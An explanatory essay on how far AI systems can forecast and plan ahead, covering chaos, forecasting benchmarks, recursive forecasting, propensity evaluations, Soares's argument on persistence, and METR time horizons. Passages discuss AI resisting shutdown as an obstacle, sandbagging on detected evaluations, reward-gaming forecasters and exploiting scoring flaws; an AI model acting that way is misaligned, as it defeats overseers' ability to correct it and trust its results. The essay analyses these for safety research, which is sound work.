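In a chaotic system, small errors double at roughly regular intervals. Suppose the error in a measurement doubles every day, and a forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,000 times its starting size. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 10 days. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely gives the error another ten doublings to get through, which buys only about 10 more days. In general,

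useful range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

The table compares this with a system in which the error grows each day by a fixed amount, equal to its starting size.

| Precision of the first measurement | Range if the error doubles daily | Range if it grows by a fixed daily amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| 10 times better | 13 days | 10,000 days |
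| 1,000 times better | 20 days | 1 million days |
| 1 million times better | 30 days | 1 billion days |

Better instruments reduce the starting error but don't change the doubling time, which is a property of the system.

Weather is the standard example of chaos. In tests reported in *VistaCast* (2026), two AI weather models, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, were accurate in the first week but diverged rapidly after the second week. Their errors soon exceeded those of climatology, which predicts what is normal for the time of year. The paper's own model stayed stable that far ahead, so the other two probably failed partly because of their design.

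Some features of the weather remain predictable for longer. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that forecasting skill fell quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and slowly after that, because the remaining skill came from parts of the system that change over weeks or months. The paper also cites earlier work in which daily local forecasts of large-scale patterns in the upper atmosphere had some skill for two to three weeks, and forecasts of averages over longer periods and wider areas had some for three to four weeks. A planner that needs only an average can therefore forecast further ahead than one that needs to know whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

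Forecasts of orbits behave more like the last column of the table. A small error in a planet's measured speed makes its predicted position drift at a fairly steady rate, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but the resulting errors take millions of years to become important.

Population also changes slowly, because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high after two decades.

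That forecast was easy to check, but many old ones are not. Open Philanthropy notes that long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that agencies may have stopped collecting the data needed to check them.

### Human experts over 25 years

Political forecasts might lose accuracy quickly, as weather forecasts do, or slowly, as population forecasts do. Sceptics about long-range forecasting argue that a small event can change the course of history. Others reply that many political arrangements are stable because opposing forces restore them after a disturbance.

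Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), using forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. Forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions.

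The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate columns show the score for giving every country the same probability, set with hindsight to the share of cases in which the event happened.

| Years ahead | Nuclear status: experts | Nuclear status: others | Nuclear status: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
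|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecast error grew with distance in time on both topics, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the increase is unrelated to skill, because more countries change over 25 years than over 5, which raises the error of even the base-rate baseline. At 25 years, the nuclear experts still had only half the baseline's error. The border forecasters had about a third less error than the baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about 12% less at 25.

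The nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. This expert also explained which countries had the means to build a bomb and what was deterring them, so the success seems to have depended on some understanding of causes.

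This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 47 people took part, 15 of them nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the nuclear declarations came from three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. The results show that useful 25-year forecasts are possible for some political questions, but not how common such questions are.

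### AI forecasters

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that this lead was equal to about a year of progress and that AI would catch up around November.

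The gap closed sooner, by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often concern one-off events, which a system can't forecast just by extending a trend in a data series.

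The human scores date from 2024, however, and the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions that newer systems answer. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that improving machines are being compared with a fixed human result. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price that the benchmark gave them, and neither had the superforecasters. A system could therefore do well on the market questions by staying close to the price, even if it had little forecasting skill of its own.

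The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. These are the average scores of a team of the ten best AI systems against a team of professionals, where 0 means equal accuracy and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
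| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

These comparisons mostly cover the near future. Metaculus ran the spring tournament from January to mid-April on questions that resolved by May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. ForecastBench ranks a new system after 50 days, so its first ranking can only cover forecasts of about seven weeks or less. AI systems of this quality are too new to have a track record on ten-year forecasts.

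In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of forecasts made at different times before an event. They tested models on 1,367 events from a prediction market, about three-quarters of them in sport. Both the models and the market became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before the outcome, but the market overtook them near the end because it responded faster to breaking news. Across all the forecasts the researchers kept, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

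An AI system's advantage over the market can therefore grow with distance in time even as its accuracy falls. A planner needs to know how accurate the system is, because its forecast can be better than the market's and still not be good enough to act on.

Longer forecasts can often be compared only with other forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Nobody can check these forecasts before 2040. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasters may have relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake.

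Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions may also be less accurate in a field that is changing quickly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. He adds that some experts disagree that there is a problem.

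It is unclear how far AI forecasting can improve. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose prediction Astral Codex Ten discusses, think AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because trained people are already close to the limit set by chance. Some people infer from this that AI gains little from long-term planning. The way errors grow in chaotic systems gives some support to the claim about forecasting. When errors double at regular intervals, a forecaster who halves the error at every distance can forecast only one doubling time further ahead with the same accuracy, though the same improvement could add years where errors grow slowly.

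### Training long forecasts from short ones

A model can also make bad long-range forecasts because its training never rewarded good ones. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem. In August 2032, Requiem's one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human superforecasters. Its users ask it to forecast an election three months away. The answer is polished and persuasive, but it soon proves wrong, even about events before the election that Requiem should have been able to predict.

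Requiem's accuracy falls beyond one month because of how its developers trained it. They rewarded every answer shortly after the model gave it, so they could base the reward on what happened only for questions that resolved within a month. For longer questions, they used another model's immediate judgement of how good the answer looked. Requiem therefore learned to forecast the next month accurately, but for anything later it learned to give answers that looked good. It may be able to make a good three-month forecast, but it has no tendency to do so.

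Arun proposes replacing the long forecast with a chain of short ones. Each month, the model predicts what it will say the following month, and only the last forecast in the chain is about the election itself. Here is how that might go for one candidate's chance of winning, with invented figures:

| Date of forecast | What the model predicts | Forecast | What happens a month later | Squared error |
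|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 60% | It says 55% | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 55% | It says 70% | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | The result | 70% | The candidate wins | 0.09 |

Every forecast earns its reward within a month, so the method can work even with a model that cares about nothing later than that.

Working backward from the last forecast shows why the August forecast should still be about the election. In October, the model does best by reporting its own estimate of the candidate's chance of winning, because the election result determines its reward. Suppose it predicts in September that an October poll is equally likely to move its forecast to 80% or 40%. Its best prediction of the October forecast is the average, 60%, which is also its own September estimate of the candidate's chance of winning. The same reasoning applies in August. If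 the model can predict a mistake in a later forecast, the later model has an incentive to avoid that mistake, provided it can detect it too.

Recursive forecasting can bring out foresight that a model already has, but it adds no information, so it can't make a chaotic system predictable. If nobody could know in August who will win, the best August forecast is still close to 50%.

The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in which a system adjusts each estimate towards its next one. The update rule is

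V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) is the next one, r is any immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, r is 0 until the result arrives and γ is 1. With α = 0.1, the September forecast of 55% would move the August estimate from 60% to 59.5%. Temporal difference learning uses these adjustments to teach a system something new. Arun mainly wants to give a capable model a reason to try, and hopes that explaining the rewards to the model will do this even before any training.

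### Where the chain could fail

Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose an optimistic bias makes each forecast 2 percentage points higher than the later forecast it predicts. The October forecast is then 2 points too high, the September one 4 and the August one 6. In a two-year chain of 24 monthly forecasts, the first is 48 points too high. Arun calculates that such a bias grows linearly under the Brier score but can grow exponentially under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

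Training should reduce the bias, because each link produces an error that the developers can measure. But if ordinary news moves a forecast by about 10 points a month, they would need around 100 questions to distinguish a steady drift of 2 points from the noise. A lack of ability does less harm than bias, because it limits the final forecast once and need not get worse with every link.

The chain also needs a trustworthy result at the end. Without one, a model could forecast 50% every month, and each forecast would match the next perfectly. The developers also have to measure the result correctly. In Arun's example, they ask which method of detecting misaligned AI will work best and score the answer on test models they built. The forecaster is then rewarded for choosing the method that does best on those test models, even if it would miss real misalignment. If asked whether AI systems will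 take over, the forecaster may expect those systems to control its reward and may give the answer they would reward. Arun therefore recommends using the chain mainly for questions that resolve well before any such takeover could happen.

The model must also believe that its rewards will work as described. If it suspects a test and expects someone to grade the answer immediately, it has the same reason to be impressive as before. It must also care about the reward. The chain would not improve the accuracy of a model that mainly wants to please its users.

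People might also use the forecasts to train another AI system. That system would have an incentive to find actions that make the forecasts or later measurements look good, which would make the forecasts less reliable. The post reports no experiments, so it is unknown how serious these problems would be in practice.

### Predicting the effects of an action

A forecast can also change the outcome. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious. The forecaster predicts a race, each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the prediction comes true because the forecaster made it. The forecaster's accurate record would not show that a different forecast might have led to a better outcome.

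A planner can rely on ordinary forecasts for things it cannot influence. The owner of a small battery can use a forecast of electricity prices, because charging one battery hardly affects them. For everything else, the planner needs to know what would happen under each action it could take. A forecast that a company's sales will fall by 10% already includes a guess about what the company will do, so the managers can't decide from it alone whether to cut prices.

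Asking an "if" question doesn't fully solve the problem. Alexander distinguishes a conditional question, such as whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win the next election, from the causal question of whether their victory would make it worse. A bad economy might help them win and then continue afterwards, so the answer to the conditional question could be yes even if their policies did no harm. A common cause misled the company with the discounts in the same way.

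Forecasting benchmarks mostly use questions about what will happen, because those can be scored. An election result shows whether a forecast of the winner was right, but not how the economy would have done under the loser. A conditional forecast can't be scored either if its condition is never met. A planner that forecasts the results of ten actions and takes one can check only the forecast for the action it took. Recursive forecasting has the same limit, because its final reward depends on an event that actually happens.

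AI systems' success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. When Alexander wrote in November 2026, the experts he consulted thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

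A forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by asking many conditional questions that hold other factors fixed, such as the state of the economy before the election. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. The method can still give the wrong answer if it leaves out an important factor.

The institute is also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to score causal forecasts directly. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times, which shows how the change affects the range of outcomes. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, so the scores themselves won't transfer to real-world forecasts. Alexander hopes that the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and the world, but nobody has yet shown this.

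## Telling the tendency to plan apart from the ability

A habit of taking the immediate reward, like Requiem's bad three-month forecasts, can have more than one cause. The system may give later rewards little weight, not look for them, or be unable to predict them.

### One rate of choices, several explanations

*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* suggests treating observed behaviour as the joint result of a part that depends on capability and a part that doesn't. In one simple version, the two multiply:

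rate of long-term choices = chance of foreseeing the later benefit × chance of acting on it once foreseen

Suppose two models have the same tendency to plan. Each chooses an option with a long-term benefit 60% of the time when it foresees the benefit, and never when it doesn't. One model foresees the benefit in 30% of cases and the other in 90%. The weaker forecaster therefore chooses the long-term option 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6), and the stronger one 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). Someone who counted only the choices would conclude that the stronger forecaster is three times as inclined to plan, although the two differ only in their ability to forecast.

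The calculation assumes that a model takes the immediate reward whenever it fails to foresee the later one. If it guesses and picks the long-term option half the time, the rates become 0.53 and 0.59, which are close despite a large difference in ability. The post also allows for a threshold of ability below which a model is too weak to show its tendency. An evaluator therefore has to know both how much ability the model has and how that ability affects its choice.

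Developers already face this problem when they test for honesty. A model that always reports what it believes will give more true answers as it learns more, so its truthfulness score rises while its honesty stays the same. Similarly, if each new model makes more long-term choices than the last, it may be because the newer models forecast better.

The same rate can also have different causes. These three invented models all choose the long-term option 18% of the time when left to themselves:

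| Model | Foresees the benefit when asked | Chooses the long-term option unaided | Chooses it when told of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor forecaster | 30% | 18% | 60% |
| Impatient chooser | 90% | 18% | 20% |
| Inattentive chooser | 90% | 18% | 60% |

The inattentive chooser can foresee the benefit but considers it without prompting only a third of the time. A reminder to think about later consequences would raise its rate to 54% but would not change the poor forecaster's rate. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* proposes measuring how much prompting it takes to produce a behaviour, which would help distinguish such cases. The post also notes that evaluators usually test capabilities by pushing a model to its limit, and propensities by watching what it does under ordinary conditions. Telling the three models in the table apart requires both kinds of test on the same choices.

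### Whether models use the skills they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, came close to this design. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score)

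Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Towers built from random pairs average 15 cm. The model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill, but it averages 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1, because the formula compares its performance with what its own skills allow.

The tests used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, so a good estimate took several readings. The researchers first tested measuring by itself and recorded the errors. They then used those errors in 10,000 simulated runs to estimate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully during the full task. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly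 equal height, or build such towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

Most of the eight models did not use their skills fully. All of them took fewer readings per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then went ahead with a poor choice of blocks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of each model.

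Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its skills allowed. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether longer conversations were confusing the models. When they led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the task themselves, so length was not the main cause of the shortfall.

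Developers often train models to be brief and finish quickly, so a model that scores low because it stopped measuring early may simply be trading accuracy for speed. The method can also overestimate how fully a model uses its skill, because researchers will underestimate the skill of a model that is careless even when measuring is its only task. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and the study left out models that reason at length because they often made up the environment's replies.

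As a test of long-term planning, the design is incomplete because it assumes that a model knows how the steps fit together. A model that plans badly could therefore look like one that isn't trying. This seldom seems to have happened, judging by the logs, although on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A version for planning would test forecasting as a separate skill. The evaluator would measure how well a model predicts the results of its actions 1, 5 and 20 steps later, calculate how well it would do if it used those predictions to choose its actions, and compare that with how well it actually does. Luo and colleagues looked inside models for a similar gap between what they can do and what they do.

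### When a tendency can be too strong

Everitt and colleagues' formula treats more goal-directedness as better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built their measure for tendencies that can also be too strong. Each task has an ideal band, running from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and a model with propensity θ is most likely to succeed in the middle of it:

chance of success ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

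The left-hand factor is small when the propensity is too weak, and the right-hand factor is small when it is too strong. The parameter *a* sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the limits of the band. The formula is scaled so that success is certain at the centre of the band and about 50% likely at either limit.

In one of their examples, a system that favours red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. Results from many tasks that tolerate different amounts of preference therefore show roughly how strong the preference is.

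The team wrote about 250 questions for each of four propensities: favouring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that models would seldom fail for lack of ability. A language model, GPT-4.1, estimated the ideal band for each question. Twelve models then answered under prompts that pushed them towards one extreme or the other, in seven grades. The correlation between the prompted level and the measured propensity was 0.9 or more in most cases, but it was 0.60 for GPT-4o's introversion and 0.41 for one small Qwen model's attitude to risk.

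Knowing the propensities helped slightly in predicting which questions a model would get right. The researchers trained a program to rank questions by how likely a model was to succeed on them, and measured how often it ranked a success above a failure. Guessing would score 50%. For models with a neutral prompt, adding propensities to a list of 18 capabilities raised the score from 67.3% to 69.3%. On six existing exams and benchmarks not designed to test propensities, the gain was 1.9 points when the program had not seen the benchmark before, and close to zero when it had.

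None of the four propensities concerns planning, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave long tasks to future work. Their method could apply to the choice between a reward of 3 now and a possible 10 three steps later. Suppose the evaluator states the probability p of the later reward and scores the results with a discount factor of 0.9. At p = 0.6, the later reward is better, and a model will take it if its own discount factor is above about 0.79. At p = 0.35, the immediate reward is better, and a model will take it if its discount factor is below about 0.95. A model that chooses correctly in both cases probably has a discount factor between about 0.79 and 0.95.

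However, some planning tasks would not fit the formula. In Samiei and colleagues' hazard fork, only agents with medium-length horizons fail, so an evaluator who assumed that a single range of horizons works best would get a misleading estimate.

### Patience without foresight

Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave such a test to 12 language models. Each of eight questions offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. The model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait. A model that names the fourth would take 18 cents early but wait rather than accept 17. For that model, a three-week delay reduces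 the value of 20 cents to about 17.5 cents, a discount factor of about 0.88.

The researchers then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The discount factor could shift by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, gave less patient answers when told to think of the future, possibly because they misread the scale, on which a higher answer means less patience. Others gave the same answer whatever the instructions, or gave answers too scattered to show a preference.

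The two responsive models also became more patient when asked to act as a finance minister, and less patient when asked to imagine a national disaster. Such a large change from one line of text suggests that the test measures how well a model plays a role at least as much as any lasting preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports similar evidence from a related test. Most models in it, including some that reason at length, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew and the delay shrank, so no single discount factor can describe their choices.

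*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discounted the future between an eighth and a third as steeply as people did on a standard questionnaire. By the usual formula for that questionnaire, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to the average person in the comparison group, and between $70 and $86 to the models.

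A model can choose a distant reward without working out whether it will arrive in time to be of use. In another test, models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and were given a deadline by which the decision had to pay off. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small model studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended largely on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum to $500,000 made almost no difference. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. Some smaller Claude models reached that level by using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

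Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen's preference directly, by adding a pattern to its internal activity. A strong setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but a slightly stronger setting spoiled the model's writing. An intervention like this might change the tendency to plan without changing the ability. To show this, researchers would have to check that the model's forecasts were as accurate afterwards as before.

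All of these tests state what the model would receive from each option and when. They can therefore show whether a model is impatient, but not whether it overlooks later consequences that nobody has pointed out. A test of long-term planning would have to describe only the present situation and the available actions.

### Testing whether distant consequences change a choice

Psychologists distinguish habits from actions chosen for their results by changing the value of the result, a method Everitt and colleagues mention among the tests used on people and animals. A rat that presses a lever because it expects food will press less once the food has made it ill, while a rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing.

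An evaluator could do much the same with an AI agent. The evaluator would give the agent a task in which some detail, such as whether a bridge is open, matters only 20 steps later, then change that detail, leave everything nearer the same, and see whether the agent's first move changed. After repeating this at other distances, the evaluator could take the greatest distance at which a change still affects the first move as a direct estimate of the planning horizon. If the move did not change, the evaluator could ask the agent for a forecast and then supply the correct one to see which row of the table the agent belonged in. The tasks would have to be unfamiliar, because otherwise the agent may repeat a move that training rewarded.

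Looking inside a model could complement this test, but earlier studies often fixed in advance how far ahead to look. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that one team looked for information about words four places ahead, and another looked up to three moves ahead in a chess program. Such studies can find foresight at the distances they examine but not how much further it extends. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead measured how much a model's activity before it begins to answer reveals about each later part of the answer. The link faded within a few words in models that had learned to produce text from a formal grammar, and lasted much longer in models that had learned to find paths. A planning horizon may therefore depend on both the model and the task, in which case no single test can establish one horizon for a model.

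### Soares's argument that ability brings persistence

The studies above treat the ability to plan and its use as separate quantities, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that the two are correlated on long tasks. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition, it would start to seem reasonable to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

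Soares argues that long tasks in the real world run into obstacles nobody foresaw, so an AI that reliably finishes them must keep returning to its original target. One that drifted towards a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish. Soares calls this persistence "wanting". He infers it from success at long tasks, while the theorems about goal-reaching agents let us infer knowledge from success at many goals.

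Soares calls his point almost tautological, and the last step of his argument is true by definition. But his premise that useful long tasks are full of surprises the AI must overcome by itself is empirical, and some useful long tasks don't fit it. An AI could process a million similar forms without meeting anything unexpected. A company could also split a year-long project into short tasks and have its staff decide what to do whenever something went wrong, so the AI would need very little of the persistence that the project requires.

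Soares makes two further claims, neither of which follows from the definition. He argues that an AI may end up pursuing something other than the goal its developers trained it for, much as people evolved to want things that led to having children and then invented birth control. He also expects an AI that is good at removing obstacles to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Chess programs show why this second claim needs its own argument. Soares accepts them as a limited case of wanting, since they steer towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, but they do nothing to stop someone switching off the computer because they search only over moves on the board. A general agent could predict a shutdown, and whether it would resist depends on what else influences its choices.

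Everitt and colleagues' results give some support to the modest part of the argument. Models that left their skills unused did worse on the larger tasks, so success required persistence as well as skill. In a separate test, models built a tower of blocks that collapsed at a certain height, and they could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that had used their skills more fully in other tasks tended to rebuild more. However, the tasks were short, and the study measured only how models pursued the goal in the prompt, so it is not evidence about whether AI systems acquire goals of their own.

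In a long review posted beneath the essay, a reader accepts the connection but thinks Soares leaves out the known ways to avoid the danger. According to the reviewer, investors complain that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals, while safety researchers are relieved that it doesn't, so solving the investors' problem removes the researchers' reason for relief. But an AI could give more weight to acting with integrity than to finishing its task. Its developers might also find a way to make it persist at a task without resisting them. Or they could decline to build such systems and keep people in the loop, which is also the aim of proposals to ban long-term planning agents.

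### How evaluators and the EU classify planning

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists "long-horizon planning" among nine dangerous capabilities. A model with this capability can make plans with many interdependent steps in many fields, adapt them to unexpected events, and plan in new settings without much trial and error. The list has no separate entry for forecasting, but the paper gives a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs as an example of skill at political strategy.

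Shevlane and colleagues classify tests of a model's tendencies as alignment evaluations. One of these checks whether a model pursues long-term goals that differ from those its developer or user gave it. A model that habitually plans far ahead to serve its user's goals fits neither this category nor that of dangerous capabilities, unless it also has the dangerous capability. Even then, the classification doesn't account for how often the model uses that capability.

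That omission matters less under their rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or its goals are bad. An evaluator can apply this rule without measuring any tendency. But a developer who then wants to release the model needs strong evidence that it will behave as intended, which again requires measuring its tendencies.

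The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also classes both planning and forecasting as capabilities. Companies can choose to follow the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. An appendix lists 14 model capabilities that could be sources of large-scale risk, and the seventh is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". The chapter's full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

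A separate list of ten propensities does not mention planning. The nearest entry covers "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, but the glossary defines none of these terms. The lists also don't fully separate propensities from abilities, since the propensities include unreliable performance, which often comes from a lack of ability. Companies that sign the code agree to consider both lists when they look for risks, but neither list limits how far ahead a model may plan.

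The code's definition of deception also includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming on it. A capable planner that did this would score low both on foreseeing benefits and on acting on them, like the poor forecaster in the table. Passing a test of foresight is therefore good evidence of ability, but failing one is weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

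## Task length as a measure of what AI agents can do

Direct tests of how far ahead AI agents plan are still rare, so most discussion relies instead on the length of the tasks that agents can finish. The best-known measure is METR's task-completion time horizon, which has risen from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about a working week for the best models of late 2026. An agent can get better at long tasks without planning further ahead, so this rise does not necessarily mean that agents' foresight has improved.

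### How METR measures it

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks by themselves, normally six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reviewers check for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring, and that METR then fits a curve to the results:

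chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found to be roughly a fifth as long. A β of 0.86 gives that ratio, and an agent with a two-hour horizon would then have these chances:

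| Time the task takes a person | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 23% |

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

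The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon might need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 40.

### From minutes to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster recent growth. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days since 2024.

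| Model | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours. The other rows are January estimates and may be slightly high for the newer models, because METR later fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered their horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

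METR's larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026), includes tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to 40 hours is a little over five doublings, or about 19 months at that rate.

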